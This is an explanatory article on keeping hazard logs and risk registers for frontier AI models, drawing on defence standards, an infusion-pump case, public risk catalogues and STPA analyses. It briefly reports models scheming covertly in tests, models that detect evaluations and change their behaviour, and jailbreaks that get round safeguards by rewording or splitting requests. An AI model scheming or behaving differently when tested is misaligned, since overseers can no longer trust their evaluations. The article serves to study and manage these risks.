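# Hazard Logs and Risk Registers for General-Purpose and Frontier AI Models

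## What a hazard log records, and what general-purpose models change

A hazard log is a running record of what could cause harm in a particular system. Safety engineers keep one for systems such as warships and medical devices, and each entry records what could go wrong, what people are doing about it and who has accepted the remaining risk. The practice developed for machines with a known purpose. AI developers, regulators and researchers are now trying to keep something similar for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into many products. The most capable of these are called frontier models.

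### Hazards, risks and two kinds of record

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday English treats as near synonyms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the definitions in the international guide ISO/IEC 51 to frontier AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and it is how a hazard turns into an accident. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, a slip would be the hazardous event, and the risk combines the likelihood of a fall with its severity.

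UK Defence Standard 00-056 defines the hazard log as a "continually updated record" of a system's hazards, accident sequences and accidents, and of how the project manages the risk from each hazard and accident. An accident sequence is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to harm. ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, quotes the standard's definition and adds that the log covers accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have.

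A risk register is broader than a hazard log. ISO, the international standards body, defines a register in its Guide 73 as a "record of information about identified risks". IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, a drilling-industry glossary, gives that definition alongside petroleum standards in which a typical entry holds a description of the risk, the actions, a responsible party, a due date and a status. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a newer vocabulary, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether good or bad, so a company can list a late supplier or a currency swing next to a fire. A hazard log covers only harm, and only for one system, but in more detail. It links each hazard to the accidents it could cause and to the measures against them, and it cites the analysis behind every decision.

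### One entry, from opening to closure

An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. In its 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the manufacturer to state where people will use the pump, how the fluid will enter the body and which patients will receive it. The rest of the hazard analysis depends on that statement.

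One hazard is free flow, where gravity rather than the pump sets the drug's flow rate. Rob Schluth of ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, recounts a 1991 case in which a nurse's aide switched off a pump delivering Pitocin, a drug that strengthens contractions in labour, and took the tubing out without first closing the manual clamp. The mother received nearly 35 times the prescribed amount, and her baby died four days later.

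A manufacturer's entry for free flow might look like this (the probability is invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A bag of potent drug hangs above the patient on an open tube |
| Hazardous event | Free flow |
| Causes | Broken valve; damaged tubing that lets in air; pump mounted far above the infusion site; tubing loaded wrongly |
| Accident sequence | Pump off, tubing removed with clamp open, free flow, overdose, death |
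| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Improbable: about 5 deaths per 10 million tubing removals |
| Mitigations | Automatic clamp on the tubing; alarm; staff close the manual clamp and check the drip chamber |
| Evidence | Tests of the complete pump system; incident and recall data |
| Owners | Manufacturer for the automatic clamp and alarm; hospital for training and maintenance; a named manager for the remaining risk |
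| Status | Open until every owner confirms completion |

The FDA's tables list free flow as a hazard, although by the ISO/IEC definitions it is closer to a hazardous event. Engineers often use these terms more loosely than their standards define them.

The entry takes its severity and probability scales from the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), a code of practice for munitions. A single death is "critical" if the victim took part in the activity and understood its risks, and "catastrophic" if the victim was a bystander, as a newborn would be. Probabilities range from "frequent" (more than 1 in 1,000) to "incredible" (less than 1 in 10 million), measured per whatever unit suits the system, which for a pump could be each removal of the tubing.

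Suppose staff leave the manual clamp open in 1 removal out of 200, and 1 free flow in 100 kills the patient. Without an automatic clamp, the chance of a death is 1/200 × 1/100, or 5 in 100,000 removals, which is "occasional" on the Ministry's scale. If the automatic clamp fails 1 time in 100, the chance drops to 5 in 10 million, or "improbable". Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent. A rushed nurse who leaves the manual clamp open may also have loaded the tubing wrongly, in which case the true figure is higher.

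Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. In this case, according to ECRI's article in the trade magazine TechNation, it arises because a damaged part can stop the automatic clamp from engaging. The alarm does not fully cover that gap, because the pump cannot detect uncontrolled flow. It can only signal that the clamp is not in place, and sometimes it fails to do so. Manufacturers therefore treat the old manual clamp as the primary protection. This fits poorly with the Ministry of Defence's order of preference, in which engineers first try to design a hazard out, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last.

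Someone then has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough. The British test is whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that weighed a risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a measure can fail an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be compulsory. In HSE's examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to save five people from bruised knees, but obviously worth spending to prevent an explosion that could kill 150. For most cases in between, inspectors compare the measures in place with good practice in the industry. HSE expects some accidents even where an employer has met the test. Meeting it does not always make an activity acceptable either, since the Ministry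 of Defence regards risks above a certain level as intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances.

Closure is the recorded decision that an entry needs no further action. Under the ASEMS procedure, each mitigation has its own owner, and the entry stays open until all the mitigations are confirmed complete. The engineers then record the evidence and the ALARP justification, and the risk owner, the person responsible for managing the risk, accepts the remaining risk. The higher the risk, the more senior the risk owner must be. The entry stays in the log after closure, even if the hazard turns out to be irrelevant. In that case, the log's administrator marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and gives the reason.

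A closed entry can reopen even if the product and the hazard haven't changed. ECRI called for safeguards against free flow in 1982. Manufacturers developed automatic clamps over the following decade, and by 1992 ECRI was advising hospitals to phase out pumps without them. In 1997 it rated such pumps "unacceptable". If a manufacturer had closed the entry for one of these pumps in 1985 because "staff will close the clamp", that decision would have been very hard to defend twelve years later.

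### The same fields for a general-purpose model

A conventional log opens with a description of the system and its scope of use, which is hard to write for a general-purpose model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) identifies the many potential uses of these models as a key challenge in governing them. The chipmaker NVIDIA faced the same problem, according to its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). NVIDIA keeps a repository of hazards, drawn partly from incident databases, but considers it suitable for models with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, it drew up a separate, much coarser list: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale.

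The users and surroundings of a general-purpose model are also not fixed in advance. The organisation that develops a model and places it on the market is its provider. A downstream provider builds a product on that model, and a deployer uses the product in its own work. When a law firm buys a contract-checking tool built on the model, the firm is the deployer, the toolmaker is the downstream provider, and the model's provider may never hear of the firm.

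**Hazard and hazardous event.** Developers find out what a model can do after training it, whereas a pump's designers know what it can do because they designed each function. New capabilities are often hard to predict "even for developers", according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. So a log can lack a hazard because nobody thought to test for the ability that creates it. Experts also disagree about what belongs in the log. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it threatens billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

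**Causes.** Feakins and colleagues trace a model's CBRN capability to relevant material in its training data. Developers cannot remove all of this material because there is so much data. The material is a cause in some sense, but unlike a broken valve, it is not a single part that an engineer can replace.

**Accident sequence.** AI developers' closest equivalent is the risk scenario, or "threat model", which describes a path by which a risk could become harm. Many of these paths involve someone who intends the harm. The FDA's guidance also covers deliberate misuse, including tampering and security breaches, but most of the pump's accident sequences stay the same once an engineer has understood them. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can try to get around a safeguard by rewording the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or switching to a different model.

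**Severity.** *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems that includes a hazard log, acknowledges that nobody can determine potential impact without knowing the operating environment or use. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there is even a negligible chance of human extinction, severity appears infinite, and so does the risk. They turn to ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to address this, but it is only a partial solution. No cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so somebody still has to assign a finite value, or at least a rank, to what could be lost.

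**Probability.** Infusion pumps have a long failure history. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) drew on 70 recalls in the FDA's most serious class between 2001 and 2017, and found inaccurate dosing to be an important source of technical risk. The gravest AI entries have no comparable history, and waiting for one would defeat the log's purpose of preventing harm. *Blueprints of Trust* would instead record the probability that the hazard occurs given a particular input. Testers can measure this, but the chance of harm also depends on how often people send such inputs and how often the resulting output leads to harm. Both vary with who is using the model and where. The Ministry of Defence's rule is to assume the worst case when information is missing, but applying it here would probably put so many entries in the top risk class that the ranking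 would stop being useful.

**Mitigations.** Engineers prefer to design a hazard out, but this is rarely possible with general-purpose models because the ability that helps an attacker often helps a defender or a student too. Developers mostly reduce the risk with further training and with filters around the model. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer could treat the remainder as residual risk. That figure is a rate of behaviour in tests, so it does not give a number of accidents per year. Mitigations can also add new entries to the log. For example, training on human feedback may make a model more sycophantic.

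**Evidence.** The main evidence is the model evaluation, a test of what a model can do, tends to do or does under attack. Its value depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's full ability, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Developers often compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say the model needs stronger safeguards. But crossing a threshold is a fact about the model, and a benchmark score may mean little in a particular use. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release, published by AAP, adds that some models can tell an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly, whereas a pump's valve works the same way on the test bench as on the ward.

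**Owner.** Shared ownership is normal even for pumps. FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies* assigns preventive maintenance and incident follow-up to hospitals. ASEMS's rule for hazards that belong to another project is to pass the information to the person with authority there and record having done so. For AI, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends reporting risk factors to downstream developers and others. Reporting informs the recipients but does not show that any of them has accepted the risk, and for a model with thousands of customers there may be no obvious person to ask.

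**Status.** The pump's entry can close because the pump, its users and its surroundings stay much the same for a while. A model's entry is harder to close because the model can acquire new uses and new attackers without changing, and because there are statistical limits to what a finite set of tests can rule out. The ALARP test is also harder to apply where no good practice exists yet. For new technology, HSE advises following existing good practice as far as it applies, then weighing each further measure from first principles. This requires the risk estimates that the earlier fields were supposed to supply.

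Feakins and colleagues are fairly optimistic all the same. They consider the frontier AI community well placed to keep hazard logs, since developers already publish evaluations and system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks and mitigations at release. The raw material does exist. To turn it into a log, someone still has to settle four questions:

- What is an entry: a hazard, a capability, a risk scenario, or a whole category such as "cyber offence"?
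- What evidence attaches to it, and does that evidence concern the model or harm in the world?
- Who owns it, and can that person act on it?
- When does it close, if it ever does?

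## Public risk catalogues and the NIST profile as starting lists

A developer with an empty register can start by copying entries from one of several lists published by researchers and standards bodies. Together, these lists contain far more items than any one team would think of. But the kind of thing counted as a risk varies between lists, so a developer who copies from two of them may enter the same problem twice under different names.

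### Three lists and how they divide the field

The largest public catalogue is the AI Risk Repository, a free database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. They built it by searching for existing classifications of AI risk, copying out each category in wording close to the original, and sorting the results (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The first release, in August 2024, held about 770 categories from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The December 2025 version, which the team described in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, holds 1,725 categories from 74 documents.

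The team sorts these risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what causes it (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy classifies risks by type of hazard or harm, and has seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from privacy to environmental harm. As the source documents describe them, AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%, while 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures reflect what people have written about, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often each kind of harm happens.

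*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue written specifically for general-purpose AI. It mostly follows the life of a model, from training data through evaluation and deployment to effects on society. Each item is either a "risk source" or a "risk management measure". A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination, and a footnote describes "hazard" as essentially the same concept. In practice, the label also covers causes, weak tests and failed safeguards. The descriptions are in the public domain, so a developer can paste them into a register. They explain what each measure is, but Gipiškis and colleagues deliberately left out when to use it. The latest revision is from November 2024.

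The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI, numbered AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile lists only 12 risks, including information security, data privacy, harmful bias and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model states confidently. It also includes just over 200 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. One action for confabulation is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs before and after deployment.

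### One concern under several headings

A patient might ask a chatbot how much of a drug to take and follow a wrong answer, or a criminal might use the same model to write malware. Both risks belong in a developer's register, but they appear in quite different places in the lists.

| List | False medical advice | Help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Harm from false information; exposure to toxic content, which includes misleading high-risk advice; overreliance by the user | Misuse by a malicious actor; a dangerous capability of the model |
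| Gipiškis and colleagues | Model property: unexpected skill at convincing medical advice; causes such as poorly calibrated confidence; overreliance | Misuse: creating malware and finding exploits; causes such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Confabulation; "human-AI configuration", which includes overreliance | Information security, which also covers attacks on the AI system itself |

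The medical case shows why the choice of heading matters. An entry headed "false information" naturally leads to a test of how often the model gets doses wrong, while one headed "overreliance" also requires the developer to study whether patients check what they read. Gipiškis and colleagues mention medical advice as an example within a monitoring measure, where the worry is that a model turns out to be surprisingly good at giving convincing advice that nobody has checked for accuracy. A developer who imported only their risk sources would miss this example.

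The cyberattack case raises the question of who owns the risk, because it can correctly be described as both misuse and a dangerous capability. Calling it misuse directs attention to the attacker, and so to account bans and request filters, while calling it a dangerous capability directs attention to the model, and so to training and capability evaluations. In the causal taxonomy, a criminal using a released model for malware would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination in the database, at 18% of risks. An entry that described the same worry as a model acquiring offensive skills could easily get a different code.

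Slattery and colleagues accept that domains overlap, but assign each database entry to its single most relevant subdomain, based on the original authors' wording. Two source documents could therefore describe the same wrong dose and end up in different subdomains because one emphasized the false information and the other emphasized the patient's trust. A single reviewer codes each risk, discussing it with the team where relevant. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would reliably make the same choices.

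### What merging does to the count

Anyone who combines all three lists will count some risks twice, because the MIT database already includes the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues. It also includes a 2024 NIST document whose coded topics closely match the generative AI profile.

The database's coding gives a rough measure of how much the two lists overlap. The Gipiškis catalogue includes risks from 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document. The NIST document includes risks from 10, nine of which are among those 20. Adding NIST's list to the catalogue brings in one new subdomain, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, which includes copyright problems. The combined list still has no entries in three subdomains: unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem, and AI welfare. This only compares headings, so two items in the same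 subdomain may be different hazards. NIST's suggested actions may also be useful for risks already in the catalogue.

The database's coding can also omit risks that a source covers. NIST's "information security" entry covers both attacks that a model helps with and attacks on the model, such as planting instructions in a document it will read. The database codes the NIST document under cyberattacks and weapons but not under security vulnerabilities in AI systems, so a developer who filtered by the vulnerabilities subdomain would apparently miss this entry.

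Each list also contains repetition. Slattery and colleagues count both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and the subcategories beneath them. Their 74 documents include three related classifications, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, with the same lead author, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind. The number of separate hazards must therefore be well below their count of 1,725 items. The Gipiškis catalogue has one item for deceptive behaviour, which gives an inaccurate model of the world as a possible cause, and another for deceptive behaviour with that cause.

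Copying entries automatically would introduce some further errors. One item in the catalogue describes how rival developers may disagree about precautions, so that a single unrestricted release undoes everyone else's caution. The catalogue labels this a "risk management measure", so an automatic import would record it as a safeguard, although it is plainly a source of risk. The MIT codes are also easy to misread. In the paper, 4.2 means cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 means fraud, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers. A register should therefore store each subdomain's name along with its number.

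Most of the duplication goes away if the developer uses list items to fill in the fields of an entry, rather than giving each item its own entry. For cyberattacks, the hazard is the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and harmful fine-tuning are causes. The hazardous event is an attacker obtaining a working exploit, and the harm might be a power cut. Items from three lists then fill one entry. Someone has to sort the items by hand, though, and it isn't always obvious where each one belongs. A jailbreak is a cause in this entry, but it also leads to dozens of other harms, so a team that fixes jailbreaks may reasonably want a single entry for them.

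### Risks nobody can measure yet

A developer can name a risk without having a way to measure it. The "Measure" part of NIST's framework addresses this problem. Measure 3.1 calls for people, methods and documents to be in place to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks, using evidence such as how a system performs once deployed. Measure 3.2 says organisations should consider approaches to tracking risk in settings where current techniques cannot assess it well or where no metric exists.

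A blank probability field is no reason to delete an entry from a register. A developer can test whether its model writes working exploits, but has no good way of counting the attackers who succeed and are never caught. It can still record the capability result, state that the frequency of attacks is unknown, and name the observation that would change its assessment. For Measure 3.2, the generative AI profile suggests a process for identifying emergent risks that includes consulting people outside the organisation. The measure is weak because it only calls for tracking approaches to be "considered", so an organisation could consider tracking a risk, decide against it, and still have followed the measure.

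Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a stricter version, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI*, which adapts NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. Under Measure 3.2, developers should track important risks they have identified even if they cannot yet measure them. The profile also recommends that they set limits on the risk they will tolerate and recheck their findings when they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Those steps bring it closer to a working register than NIST's text, which leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

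CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1, from 2025, the profile's first annual update. In February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents, which can make decisions and pursue sub-goals on their own. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the centre considers model-centred approaches inadequate for the risks of agents. A developer whose model powers both a chatbot and an agent now has two Berkeley profiles to reconcile.

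### Residual risk for those downstream

Elsewhere in its framework, under Manage 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the negative residual risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users. It defines these risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This documentation is the closest the framework comes to the handover in a hazard log, where one party tells the next what danger remains.

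Adding up the risks in a merged list, as that definition requires, can give the wrong total. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance per year that its model contributes to a major power cut (an invented figure), and enters it once under misuse and once under dangerous capabilities. Both rows describe the same power cut, but adding them gives 4%. A missing row makes the total too low, and readers can't tell from the total which error is larger. Taken literally, "unmitigated" also excludes what a hazard log calls residual risk, such as the malware requests that a filter misses.

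A sum of residual risks would not be much use to the recipient. A company building a hospital chatbot, for example, needs to know which kinds of dosage question the model still gets wrong after mitigation, how often, and which languages nobody tested. The entry "Confabulation: residual risk remains" would complete a form, but the company couldn't use it to decide what to fix.

### Is a long list worth the trouble?

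Gipiškis and colleagues favour a long list because they assume, as is standard in safety engineering, that people overlook things and that no method of identifying risks is certain to be complete. Experienced specialists help, and so does going through a checklist, which they say significantly lowers the chance of an omission. They warn that their own list is not exhaustive. The MIT figures partly support their argument. The typical document in the database covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a developer relying on a single published framework would usually start without most of them. Developers' own lists of tracked risks are even shorter, often just a few categories.

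But a register has to be maintained. If reviewing an entry took half an hour, one pass through 1,725 of them would take a full-time employee about five months. Many of those reviews would produce nothing useful. Slattery and colleagues found some source descriptions too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and set aside 87 items that were not risks by their definition. Subdomains such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" describe real problems that no engineer at a single company can resolve. The database has no likelihoods or severities for ranking entries. The same group runs an expert survey on which risks would be most severe and who is responsible for them, and a database of mitigations, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these as separate resources. A developer has to match them to the risks, and then find out whether a mitigation works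 on its own model.

A longer list doesn't guarantee fewer omissions in practice, either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though a growing number of systematic taxonomies is available. Slattery is a co-author, so this criticism doesn't come from opponents of catalogues. Published lists also lag behind the technology. Only 7% of the documents in the MIT database cover risks from AI systems interacting with one another, although companies already run AI agents in large teams.

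On balance, long lists seem useful for identifying risks but not for the stages after that. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, which is much less work than adopting every row. A developer could draft its own entries from what it knows of the model, compare them with the subdomains, and open the detailed items only where it finds a gap. It should keep the items it rejects on record with a reason, as the Ministry of Defence's guidance requires for hazards that prove irrelevant. From a short note such as "Out of scope: the model cannot act on other systems", the next reviewer can see exactly what to reconsider when the company turns that model into an agent.

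## Hazards as safety engineers would log them

Safety engineers usually fill a hazard log by working out how one particular system could cause harm, rather than by drawing on a list. They call this process hazard analysis. By 2021, OpenAI had tried it on Codex, a language model it had trained further on public GitHub code to write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives some of the findings. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, a framework built at OpenAI.

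### Codex and the military risk matrix

A conventional risk assessment depends on engineers already knowing what their system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew that about Codex, so Khlaaf and colleagues tested it first. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but performed poorly with four or more. It also failed whenever several processes had to run at once and coordinate. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

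They looked for hazards in six areas: applications of the model; alignment, meaning whether the model does what its user intends; system design and implementation; regulatory and legal oversight; defence and security; and economic and environmental impacts.

To rank the hazards, they adapted a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which combines four levels of severity with five of probability. They often lacked the data for numerical probabilities, so they used words, from "frequent" (A) to "improbable" (E). They judged the usual definitions of severity too narrow for language models, and added incitement, radicalisation, discriminatory harm and "consequential error". An error is consequential if false information leads someone into a damaging decision, which excludes trivial mistakes such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

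Each combination of severity and probability leads to a decision. Khlaaf and colleagues give three simplified entries:

| Hazard | Before controls | Controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups build weapons or aerospace systems more easily | 1E: acceptable with management review | Rate limits; limits on generating helper functions | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Suggested code encodes bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies; blocked outputs; documentation; data curation | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects |
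| A prompt that contains bugs produces code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable | Code analysis tools; targeted training; documentation | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects |

These are close to hazard log entries. The full versions also give trigger events, effects and a way to verify the controls, such as red teaming (attacking the model to find its weaknesses). But the table has no column for an owner or a status. Two of the three entries end with a decision for upper management, and there is nowhere to record what management decided.

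The controls in the weapons entry lower the severity from catastrophic (1) to major (3), which is odd because a rate limit would make a weapon harder to build but no less deadly. The decision is the same before and after the controls. The 2022 rating of "improbable" would be badly out of date in a current log, because it depended on Codex being unable to write more than short, tightly specified pieces of code. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and called for continuous evaluation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the scenario of a coding agent working on a frontier developer's own code and infrastructure.

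### How STPA works

The Codex team had a good way of ranking hazards, but their six headings were only a rough guide to finding them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems, is a more systematic way to find them. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

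This suits language models, because a model that gives a wrong answer usually hasn't broken. Carlucci and colleagues considered two older methods but did not use them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways in which individual components fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) assumes well-defined process steps, each with a clear design intent.

STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. They also decide where the system ends.
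2. They draw the control structure. This is a diagram of the controllers (people, teams or programs), the commands they give, which STPA calls control actions, and the feedback they receive.
3. They ask four questions about each control action. Could it cause a hazard if nobody provides it? If somebody does provide it? If it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? If it lasts too long or stops too soon? Each "yes" is an unsafe control action.
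4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen. The answers are loss scenarios, and their causes can include bugs, missing feedback, conflicting goals and false beliefs about the state of the system.

The analysts then write constraints that would prevent these problems, partly by rewriting each hazard as a prohibition. For example, "The pump delivers the drug at an uncontrolled rate" becomes "The pump must not deliver the drug at an uncontrolled rate".

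STPA defines "hazard" differently from conventional hazard logs. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, quotes the method's handbook, which defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the infusion pump, the STPA hazard would be free flow, while a conventional log would list the bag of drug. Anyone who copies STPA results into a conventional log therefore has to convert the entries to that log's definition.

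### A model that answers from documents

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) applies STPA to a language model that answers questions from stored documents. Charnetzki and Pomales carried out the case study for the US Department of Defense, and the Systems Engineering Research Center hosts it. In the fictional setting, a business analyst uses the system to spot trends in competitors' activity and answer senior managers' questions quickly.

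The technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model turns the analyst's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search component finds stored passages with similar vectors, and the language model uses those passages to write an answer.

Charnetzki and Pomales drew on Schulker's *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (2024), which covers a similar tool for military staff who must work through orders of more than 100 pages. Together, the two sources contain most of an analysis, and the rest is easy to fill in.

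**Losses and hazards.** The loss Schulker identifies is a planning decision based on faulty information. For the business analyst, the loss could be managers entering a market because of false sales figures. The hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer.

**Control structure.** The analyst asks the system questions and passes its answers to managers. Inside the system, the embedding model feeds the search component, which feeds the language model. The analyst receives the answer and any sources it cites as feedback.

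**Unsafe control actions.** Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions, including the search component missing relevant records, the language model giving a non-factual response, and no human overseeing the output. Some of these don't fit the method well, since a search component that returns records isn't issuing a command. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to models trained by reinforcement learning, describes a similar problem in which STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones.

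The analyst's decision to forward an answer fits the method better. The analyst might withhold a correct answer out of distrust, forward a wrong one, forward a correct one after the managers have met, or keep using an answer after the figures have changed.

**Loss scenarios.** Suppose the company's files contain two sales figures for the same competitor, and the search component returns the older one. The language model includes it in its answer with no sign of doubt and cites a real document. The analyst has ten minutes left, sees the citation and forwards the answer without opening the document. Charnetzki and Pomales provide questions that would reveal such causes, for example whether the stored data contradict each other and how users will judge whether an answer is good enough.

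The log entry might then look like this:

| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Contradictory files, and a model that writes fluently from any of them | Control structure |
| Hazardous event | The system returns a wrong answer that looks sound | STPA hazard |
| Accident sequence | Old figure retrieved, confident answer, analyst forwards it unchecked, managers act on it | Unsafe control action and loss scenario |
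| Causes | Outdated files; no dates shown beside sources; deadline pressure | Loss scenario |
| Harm | The company loses money in the wrong market | Loss |
| Mitigations | Remove outdated files; show dates; second check on figures for managers | Constraints |
| Risk level | High technical risk, high impact | Expert ratings |
| Evidence | Tests of whether the search finds the right passages; trials with users | Test plan |
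| Owner, residual risk, status | Blank | Not an STPA output |

The loss scenario becomes the log entry because it includes causes that particular people can address. "The system returns a wrong answer" is too broad, since that entry would stay open as long as language models make mistakes. "The analyst forwards a wrong answer" is narrower but gives no cause, so nobody can tell whether to fix the files, the screen or the deadline.

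Logging each hazard separately produces a lot of entries. If each of Schulker's 17 unsafe control actions had three loss scenarios, one question-answering tool would need 51 entries. Charnetzki and Pomales found that long lists of hazards quickly become overwhelming and repetitive, so they grouped the worst cases into six "critical hazard scenarios". AI specialists rate the technical risk of each scenario, and people who know the work rate its impact. Only one scenario, in which poor output goes undetected, scores high on both. The scenario in which a malicious user obtains malicious content scores high on technical risk and moderate on impact, while the one in which a harmless question gets an unacceptable reply scores low on both. A team could use the six scenarios as headings and write detailed entries only under those that score high.

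Schulker also used the unsafe control actions to check the available evidence, and found that in early 2024 the published metrics for language models were little help in measuring cyber and information security risks, such as the model revealing information it shouldn't. A developer who started from the existing benchmarks would probably have missed that gap.

### What STPA would cost a frontier developer

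Mylius reports that frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but describe no systematic method. Mylius wants STPA to complement capability thresholds and evaluations, and says other systematic methods might find the same causes.

According to Mylius, the main benefit of STPA is that it covers people and organisations as well as software. An analyst can find, for instance, that a security team lacks the authority to enforce a shutdown, which no test of the model would reveal. STPA also traces every unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss, so when a system changes, the developer can see which parts of the analysis to redo. If there is an accident, investigators already have a diagram of who controls what.

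To estimate how much effort the analysis takes, Mylius relies mostly on a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that's right, the effort was small for the benefit, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns service failures at a company that knew its own system well. Mylius doesn't treat the pilot as conclusive and recommends that developers without a structured method run a small trial, in which one or two people analyze one risk scenario and record the hours spent and the new scenarios found. They would need a few weeks of training if they already work in system safety.

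The work grows quickly with the size of the system. At four questions per control action, analysts of a system with 25 control actions must answer 100 questions before they look for causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes the effort STPA takes, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, checkable tasks. But using them creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to such a tool, and the hazards it identified included model calls that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the whole analysis.

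Mylius also argues that without a systematic method, a developer can't be highly certain that it has found every significant risk. That seems right, but a method doesn't provide that certainty either. Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and arrive at different hazards. STPA does record each judgment, so a reviewer can see which control action an analyst left out.

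### Starting before deployment

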